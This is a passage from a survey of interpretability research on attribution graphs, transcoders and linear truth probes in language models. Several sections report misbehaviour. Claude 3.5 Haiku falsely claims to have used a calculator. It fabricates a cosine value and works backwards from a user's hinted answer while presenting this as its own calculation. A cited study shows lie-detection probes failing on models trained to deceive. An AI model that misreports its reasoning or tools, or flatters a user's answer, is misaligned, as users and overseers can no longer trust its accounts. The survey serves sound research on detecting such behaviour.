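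They also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron-like features alone. The other features alone scored only 0.05. Ameisen and colleagues had reported that transcoders worked better than raw neurons as a replacement for the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result, but when they added a small trained correction to the neurons' output, the neurons predicted the model's behaviour better than the transcoders did.

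The case against transcoders is incomplete. They pick out some things that neurons don't, such as specific two-word phrases. A transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how well the remaining features predict the results of interventions, and they examined cross-layer transcoders only briefly. Still, if someone finds a feature that seems to track truth, it would be sensible to train a second transcoder and check whether the feature reappears.

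The choice of network to intervene on also matters. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended attribution graphs to a model that takes images as well as text, and found that changing features had the effects they expected. They ran all these experiments on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers. The results confirm that they interpreted this version correctly, but don't show whether the original model works the same way.

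### Labels and targets

Researchers label each feature in an attribution graph by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, looking at which output tokens it promotes, and checking what it connects to. The label is a guess at a rule that fits those examples, and several rules often fit. When Ameisen and colleagues plotted features' activity on every possible two-digit addition problem, they discovered that their labels from text examples had often been wrong. Features also tend to be narrower than their labels. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, only a collection of more specific ones.

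Lindsey and colleagues gave the label "known answer" to features that are active when Haiku is asked about something it can answer, and that suppress its tendency to decline. These features may respond to familiarity rather than to whether the model has the answer, since they are also weakly active in at least one case where the model recognises a person's name and then gives a wrong answer. Interventions can show that the features affect whether the model answers, but both interpretations predict that effect. Distinguishing between them requires prompts where the model is familiar with the subject but doesn't know the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group and label features with less manual work, but automatic labels need the same test.

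One way to rely less on labels is to trace backwards from a quantity that researchers have defined with data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this with probes for four concepts, including truth. They built one graph that ends at the probe's score and another, for the same prompt, that ends at the next token. Then they ablated the features found only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. For the truth probe at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the results were:

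| Features ablated | Truth score | Prompts where the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.87 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 29.84 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 41.84 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 2.93 | 67% |

Features that appeared only in the next token's graph could change what the model wrote without changing the truth score. For toxicity, the separation also held in the other direction, since removing the features specific to the toxicity probe cut its score by more than half and never changed the next token. Truth was harder to separate, because most of the truth score depended on features that the model also used to predict the next token.

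The experiment doesn't show that the model uses its truth signal when it writes. The shared features might represent the subject of the sentence or its grammar, which both the probe's score and the next-word prediction depend on. Removing those features would disrupt both, even if the next word never depended on truth. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, the truth score was already close to zero and no ablation moved it much. Any fault in the probe also carries over to the graph. If the probe responds to familiar wording rather than truth, the graph traces how the model recognizes familiar wording.

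## What tracing has shown about calculated, guessed and invented answers

Arithmetic is a good test of whether an answer depends on the facts, because changing one number in the question changes the right answer, and a calculator can check it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled several arithmetic problems, and for some of them found no sign that it had calculated anything.

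### A sum that Haiku works out

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One route finds the last digit, 5, through a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The other estimates the sum at about 92. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the two routes in the graph.

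The last-digit feature looks like one cell of a memorised addition table, but it is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the year comes next. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Haiku gave 1995 a probability of 98.6%. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature, Haiku's top prediction became 1997. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the top prediction became 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. Haiku may well have seen citations of that volume in training, but a memorised link between the volume and its year would not have produced 1998, so a step in a calculation helped to cause the answer.

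### Calculating, guessing and working backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku two problems with the floor function, which rounds a number down to a whole number. In one, a user asked for floor(5 × √0.64) and claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that √0.64 = 0.8 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the graph, features for "64" and for taking a square root activate a "√64 → 8" feature, which promotes the digit 8.

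The other problem was floor(5 × cos(23423)), which Haiku can't work out directly. Without a hint from the user, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave the cosine as −0.8939. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755. The graph shows no calculation that produced Haiku's number. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a calculation missing from the graph, or a guess informed by statistics, since the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

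When the user claimed to have got 4, Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. In this graph, the 4 from the user's hint and the 5 from the multiplication Haiku was about to do together activate a "4 ÷ 5 → 0.8" feature. Haiku had divided the user's answer by 5, then presented the result as a step towards that answer.

Interventions supported this reading. Haiku normally wrote "8" after "0." with a probability of 67%. Suppressing any one of the five feature groups on the route cut this to 9% or less. But the best evidence came from changing the user's claim:

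| User's claim | Cosine that Haiku wrote | Its answer | Square root that Haiku wrote | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

With a claim of 4, the two problems produce the same numbers, so nobody could tell from the replies which answer came from the hint until the claim was changed. The cosine is the same in every row, so an answer that depended on it would have stayed the same. This is close to a test of Nozick's adherence condition, with the fact fixed and the circumstances varied, and Haiku fails it on the cosine.

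The test also avoids most of the doubts about attribution graphs, because it doesn't rely on a transcoder, on anyone's label for a feature or on activations at unnatural strengths. The prompts are ordinary, since users often suggest answers, and the researchers ran them on the original model. The graph adds an account of how the model reached its answers, which the replies alone would not reveal.

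In the row where the user claimed 3, the right answer is 3, because five times 0.755 is 3.78, which rounds down to 3. Haiku supported its answer with a false cosine, but the answer was true because the user happened to be right. An accuracy test would count it as a success.

For the square root, the table shows only that the answer did not follow the hint. The hint did affect the text. When the hint was 2 or 3, Haiku wrote that its original calculation was incorrect, but still answered 4. To show that the answer depends on the number under the root, an experimenter would have to change that number too. Even then, Haiku could be recalling "√64 → 8" as a stored fact. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the hint for the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy are involved, but their method treats attention as fixed and so can't trace the choice.

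### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

Michael Batkin is an invented person. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "pickleball", a reasonable guess for a model trained to predict text. When a user asks which sport he plays, Haiku responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so declining seems to be the default, and "unknown name" features activate them further. When the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate the "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

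The researchers tested this account by changing one group at a time. The strengths below are multiples of normal activation:

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Most likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | A refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5 | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
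| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" (91%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | A refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | "Basketball" (99%) |

Most of the changes had the expected effect, but the last one, activating the "unknown name" features, did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. Stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. The other changes needed 5 to 20 times the normal activation. The experiments support the claim that these features affect whether Haiku answers, but they are weaker evidence that the features mostly determine this at their normal strength.

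The "known answer" features affect whether Haiku answers, but the answer itself comes from elsewhere. In Jordan's case, it comes from features for Jordan and for sports. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport more or less at random.

The gate can also open by mistake. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team. The "known answer" features were inactive, and Haiku said that it couldn't name one with confidence. When the researchers raised the features to 15 times their normal strength, Haiku described Batson as the author of "The Batson Principle", a non-existent work on business ethics. Asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known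 answer" features were weakly active without any intervention in this case, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

In one of the published transcripts, Haiku goes on to correct itself and names a paper that Karpathy did co-write. The network therefore seems to have stored a correct answer but produced the more famous title first, though it may simply have recognised his name and had no correct answer stored. In both cases, the features that let the first answer through did not depend on whether it was true.

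Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in three smaller open models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They looked for the features that best separated the two groups across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, one feature was active for the film "12 Angry Men" and another for the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

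They steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities, with ten random features as a control. Adding the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% in every category, and removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced them. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so these interventions, too, were very strong. The "unknown" feature also made later attention heads attend less to the entity's name, which would interfere with recalling facts as well as with the decision to answer.

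These features cannot represent knowledge of a particular answer, at least in the prompts that Ferrando and colleagues used to find them. In a typical prompt, "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", they measured activity at the end of the film's title. A transformer's activity at any point in a text depends only on the text up to that point, so the activity there is the same whether the sentence goes on to ask for the director or for an obscure detail. At best, the feature predicts that the model can recall some facts about the film. It doesn't show whether the model can recall the fact that the user wants, or whether that fact is true, since a model can recall a learned falsehood in the same way.

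Ferrando and colleagues had to look for a different feature, at a position after the end of the question, to predict errors on particular questions. The best one they found in an earlier Gemma chat model is also active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown". It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

### Features for the correct option

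The answer to a multiple-choice question is already in the prompt, so the model has to select it rather than recall it. Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original attribution graph did not show why Haiku attended to option B, so the researchers searched by hand and found three features that were active on the correct option.

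Kamath and colleagues later showed how Haiku uses these "correct answer" features. Certain attention heads read from positions where the features are active, and do so more strongly when the model has to pick an option. Suppressing the features on 1945 and activating them on one of the other years changed the answer to that year. The features seem to arise from a combination of "end of World War II" in the question and "1945" in the option, but error nodes hid most of the details.

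This shows that Haiku uses the features, and they seem to mark the correct option. But they could instead mark the option Haiku is going to pick, or the one most closely associated with the words of the question. In the World War II question, 1945 fits all three descriptions. Association alone would be enough to single it out, because neither 1776 nor 1865 has much to do with that war.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested whether the features follow the model's choice by getting the model to pick options it would otherwise have rejected. They wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly, then put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on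 the wrong one.

A "refuse and redirect" feature caused the wrong answers by interfering with the attention heads that normally select the correct option. Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. The feature followed the correct option even when Haiku's answer did not, so it can't simply be a marker for the letter Haiku is about to output.

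The feature could still mark what Haiku would have answered without the pressure. Haiku got all 129 questions right under normal conditions, so its usual answer always matched the truth. To separate the two, researchers would need questions that Haiku confidently gets wrong, such as ones about common misconceptions. If the feature marked the popular wrong option, it would be tracking what the model has learned to accept. Researchers would need a different test to check whether the feature reflects an association between words. For example, they could offer 1939 and 1945 as options and ask when the war began, then when it ended. Both years are closely linked to the war, but a feature for correctness should switch from 1939 to 1945 when the question changes.

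One result from Kamath and colleagues makes it less likely that a related mechanism relies purely on association. The attention heads that compared "yellow" with "banana" also responded differently to "18 + 5 = 23" and "18 + 6 = 23". The heads matched the second number against a feature for numbers separated by 5, and Haiku did not seem to calculate the sum and compare it with 23. This matching does check the claim, although the evidence comes from one pair of prompts.

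Other models may not rely on such features. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* tested models from Meta's Llama 3 family with the options placed before the question. A model that reads "B) 1945" before the question can't yet mark that option as correct. Still, in three combinations of model and subject, accuracy stayed above 90% with the options first, and nearly the same attention heads contributed to the answer in both orders. This suggests that these models mainly use another mechanism. However, the same heads could serve two mechanisms, and nobody has repeated the comparison on Haiku, so the result limits how far the Haiku finding generalises but doesn't overturn it.

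### From selected cases to a larger sample

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and say the selection is biased. One good case can refute a general claim, such as that a model's written steps always show how it reached its answer, or that it declines whenever it lacks the answer. But one case doesn't show how often Haiku works backwards from a hint. The sample also probably favours answers that depend on a few strong routes, since answers that depend on dozens of weak ones are harder to trace. And in the cosine example, the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, an advantage that an auditor of a new model would not have.

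Estimating how common such behaviour is takes a method that works on hundreds of questions without anyone reading a graph. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to test whether models settle on an answer before they write out any reasoning. They gave five small open models four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they took the activations at the last token before the reasoning and averaged them separately over 500 training questions according to the model's eventual answer. The probe direction is the difference between the two averages:

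w = μ_yes − μ_no.

They scored each of 500 new questions by the cosine similarity between its activation and w. These are the averages over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.91 |
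| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.75 |

On the first two tasks, written reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, and the probe could predict the answer nearly perfectly before the model wrote any of it. On logical deduction, reasoning helped and the answer was much harder to predict, as expected if the model was working out the answer as it wrote. Sports fell in between, with reasoning raising accuracy by nine points although the answer was already fairly predictable. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

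Cox and colleagues then took questions that the model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to the activations at every position after the prompt. This often flipped the answer. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the control vectors did in every combination, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. The control vectors also flipped some answers, but their flip rate levelled off at around 50%, the rate to expect from a model that is guessing.

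When steering flipped an answer, the reasoning changed too. One model that had correctly classified a sports statement wrote, after steering, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reached the opposite conclusion. Other replies stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues argue that these replies are too well organised to result from general damage to the model. But they steered at every position, including the tokens of the final answer, so some of the flips may have come from directly making "yes" or "no" more likely rather than from changing an earlier decision. In a model trained to reason before answering, a probe could still predict the answer to some extent, but steering rarely changed it.

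This evidence is broader than any single graph, and it suggests that the cosine reply was not an isolated case. In small models, at least, the answer can often be predicted before the reasoning is written. However, Cox and colleagues labelled the training questions by the model's own answers, right or wrong, so a direction found this way would pick up a guess, a bias or a remembered phrase as readily as the truth. To look for truth in particular, researchers have to base the labels on the facts.

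## How truth probes are built and how far they generalise

To train a truth probe, researchers label each statement true or false, regardless of what the model would answer. Other properties of the statements can also match these labels, so most of the dispute over truth probes is about how well they work on statements unlike those in the training set.

### From labelled statements to a direction

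Researchers start with a few hundred or a few thousand statements that are clearly true or clearly false, in roughly equal numbers. They run the model on each statement and save the activation vector at one layer and one position. The position is usually the last word or the full stop, because activations at earlier positions can't reflect the whole statement. The layer is often near the middle, because early layers mostly process individual words and the last ones mostly predict the next token. They then fit a probe to some of the statements and test it on the rest.

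Logistic regression is a common way to fit one. It chooses the vector w and the constant b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where p = σ(w·h + b) is the probe's output, y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the sum runs over the training statements. A simpler method takes the difference in means, as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no" answers:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

with μ⁺ for the true statements and μ⁻ for the false ones. A statement's score is then θ·h, after the researcher subtracts the overall average from h.

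Marks and Tegmark (2023) pointed out in *The Geometry of Truth* that the two methods can disagree even when a network represents truth along a single line. For example, a hypothetical network whose activations have two coordinates could add (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. It could also add (3, 3) if the statement is about a city and (−3, −3) if it isn't.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
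|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| True, about something else | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 |
| False, about a city | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| False, about something else | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0). That is the direction this network uses for truth, but it classifies these statements poorly because the city feature pushes half of them to the wrong side of zero. Logistic regression would find (1, −1), which cancels the city feature and classifies all four statements correctly. But truth never affects the second coordinate in this network, so steering along (1, −1) would also change something else. The direction that classifies best may therefore be the wrong one to intervene on. Marks and Tegmark keep the difference in means as their truth direction. When they classify new statements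 from the same dataset, they correct for interference separately, by multiplying by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe that needs labels can only be trained on questions that people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

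For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the method writes one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the model's activations on both. The most obvious difference between them is the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

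(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would also have zero consistency loss, so the other term, the confidence loss, penalises this by falling only as the smaller probability approaches zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0.25. The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. In the first example, that average is 0.85.

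The loss stays the same if true and false swap places, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of those datasets, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Probes trained on one dataset often did about as well on the others. The method also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When wrongly answered questions were placed before each test question, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have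 knowledge that it doesn't output, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect on its answers, so the prompt may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

Contrast-consistent search is weakest in its assumption that few features besides truth flip between a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) argued that consistency can pick out any prominent feature that flips this way. Suppose that every prompt mentions a user's guess. For each question, exactly one of "Yes" and "No" agrees with the user. A probe that gives 1 to the version that agrees and 0 to the other has zero loss. A perfect truth probe can't do better, so the loss gives no reason to prefer it, and training is likely to find whichever feature stands out more. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same problem: the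 method removes the most salient difference, which is between the two answer words, and then assumes that the next most salient difference is knowledge.

This objection seems decisive against treating a low loss as evidence of truth. The method may still find truth, but researchers again need labels to check that separately.

### Held-out topics and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on statements labelled true or false. To guard against shortcuts, they tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. The 6,084 statements covered cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made the false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Each probe was a small neural network with three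 hidden layers rather than a linear one.

On OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy at the best layer, ranging from 61% on statements about animals to 81% on those about cities. The same classifier reached only 54% using representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording alone didn't easily reveal which statements were true. OPT's own verdicts, prompted with a few solved examples, were also about 54% accurate. The activations evidently carried more information about truth than the model's verdicts. Azaria and Mitchell reported an average of up to 83%, depending on the model.

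A few months later, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model. The probes did well on new topics, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts depending on the layer. But on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original topics, including the plain versions of the test facts, and added 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They reported that contrast-consistent search also failed to generalise in basic ways.

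A probe that was right on 82% of plain facts and was unaffected by the word "not" would be right on about 18% of the negations. The real probes scored between that and the 50% expected by chance, as if they mostly responded to whether the words belonged together and only partly to the negation.

A probe can fail on negations even if the model represents truth, as another invented network shows. Let the first coordinate be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let the second be 2 if the words usually go together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and −2 if they don't. "Paris is in France" is at (1, 2) and "Paris is in Japan" is at (−1, −2). A probe trained on these two statements uses the difference in means, (2, 4), and scores them 10 and −10. But "Paris is not in Japan" is at (1, −2) and scores −6, while "Paris is not in France" is at (−1, 2) and scores 6, so the probe gets both negations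 wrong. If the training data contain all four statements, the means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the probe no longer uses association and gets all four right. A probe that fails on negations may therefore have found a mixture of truth and association because its training data didn't separate them.

### The case for a linear truth direction

Marks and Tegmark used the same idea to look for a better direction. They wrote simple statements and their opposites about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They then ran these through Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

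Researchers can also use negated statements to separate truth from likelihood, meaning how probable the model finds the text. For plain statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability assigned by the largest model. The correlation is −0.63 for the negated versions and −0.89 for negated statements about translations. For example, the model rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although this makes the statement false.

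Several results suggested that the larger models have a general truth feature. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers separated into true and false along opposite directions, as they would if the separation came from some surface feature. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along a common direction. In both models, probes trained on the two kinds of statement together classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, although number comparison and translation have little in common. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood were opposed, so likelihood alone can't explain the truth probes' success.

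They then tested whether the directions affected the model's verdicts. To find where to intervene, they took a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and patched in activations from the same prompt about Toronto, one position and layer at a time. Patching affected the verdict in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the final position, where the model outputs its verdict. The activations at the name presumably only identify the city, and those at the final position already hold the answer, so they looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement.

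There they shifted the activations of false translations along each probe's direction, by the amount that separates the average false statement from the average true one on that probe. If d is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect is

(d after the shift − d on false statements) / (d on true statements − d on false statements).

A value of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does real true ones. The reverse experiment subtracts the direction from true statements. These are some of the results:

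| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
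| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

All the truth probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the smaller model the difference in means had a far larger effect on the output. High accuracy is therefore not enough to identify the direction that most affects the output.

In the last row, a direction for likelihood, trained on text with no truth values, moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdict on false statements most of the way to "true". Marks and Tegmark called this a surprisingly good baseline and suggested that it arose because they ran the interventions on plain translations, for which truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95. Moving an activation towards "likely" might well move it towards "true" too. The interventions therefore show that these directions affect the verdict, but are weaker evidence that the effect comes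 from truth. Negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would have been a better test.

Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief.

### One direction or several

If larger models have a more general truth direction, some of the early failures may have been due to the models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues made this argument in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (June 2025). They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about one topic and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, repeating this across six topics and eight Llama models.

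The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They succeeded on four in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success. A score above 0.5 shows that the direction for plain statements has something in common with the one for negated statements, but a probe that scored 0.6 would be of little use for checking answers.

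They also ran a control that the early studies lacked, testing probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. For statements about animals, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights. So the separation between true and false statements came from training the language model rather than from the probes.

The remaining tests mainly used Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on simple plain and negated statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", although for three topics they did noticeably worse with "or". They carried over to multiple-choice exam questions and short trivia answers too, and generally ranked the exam answers better than probes that Bao and colleagues had trained on exam questions. Simple statements may give a cleaner signal because the model is more likely to have learned whether they are true.

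As a practical test, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and kept those the probe rated more likely true than false. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1% while keeping 80% of the answers. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the discarded answers were correct. The filter therefore removed few correct answers, but it also kept nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

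*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) extended the comparison to 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, though its detectors had the slightly different task of recognising when a model was lying. When a prompt induced the lies, two activation probes and two other detectors all improved as models became more capable. Both probes got sharply worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to state the opposite of what they believed. More capable models may well have clearer truth directions, but a probe that works well under ordinary conditions can still fail after a model has learned to deceive.

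### Typos, word order and translation

A feature that tracks truth should also do so when a statement's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (October 2025) on ten models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three question-answering datasets. They altered each dataset by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value.

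Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in the probes' scores means that true and false statements were harder to tell apart in the activations, at least for probes of this kind. The drop can't result from training a probe on clean text and testing it on altered text.

They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)),

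where u₁ to u_N are the statement's tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose between ten equally likely ones. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity agreed closely with how often the statement's phrases occurred in those data.

On the original statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as perplexity rose, for every kind of probe and on all four datasets. The decline was much steeper in some models than in others, with a standardised slope of −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study. It was about as steep when Haller and colleagues kept only exam questions that the model answered correctly. Translation was an exception, because it lowered the score more than the other changes did but didn't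 measurably raise perplexity.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. That may be too strong. A typo can make a city's name unrecognisable to the model, which then can't judge the claim, however well it tracks truth on readable text. Yoda's word order also changes which word comes last, and the probes read the activation at the last token. The results on translated text are harder to explain in these ways, although machine-translation errors could account for part of the drop. It is safest to conclude that a truth signal which is nearly perfect on textbook sentences can be much weaker on ordinary messy text. Such a signal fails Nozick's adherence condition, because the probe's reading changes even though the fact doesn't.

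The result on negation helps with the older dispute. Negation did not hurt the performance of new probes on Llama 3.1 8B, and Haller and colleagues infer that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probes, not the model's representations. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the models. Both can be right, because a model may separate true from false negated statements along a different direction from the one it uses for plain statements. A new probe would find the direction for negated statements even though an old one would miss it. Marks and Tegmark saw roughly this in the middle layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, where the directions for plain and negated city statements were nearly at right angles. Such a model carries information about truth but doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

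### Why a truth direction would form

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy transformer shows in detail how a truth direction can form. It learns one because true statements appear near other true ones in its training data. Each training example has four tokens: a subject and an attribute, then another subject and attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random.

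Suppose that the model has memorised the correct pairs and that there are very many attributes. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If it uses the first pair to work out which kind of example this is, it can predict the correct attribute with certainty in true examples and spread its probability evenly in false ones. The average saving in prediction loss is

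H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit when half of the examples are false, but only 0.08 bits when 1% are. A linear separation of true from false still emerged with 1% false examples, after about 7,500 training batches. The network had memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the network computes the signal. An attention head combines the subject x and the attribute y into a vector of the form

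−α₁ x + α₂ x′ + β₁ g(x) − β₂ y,

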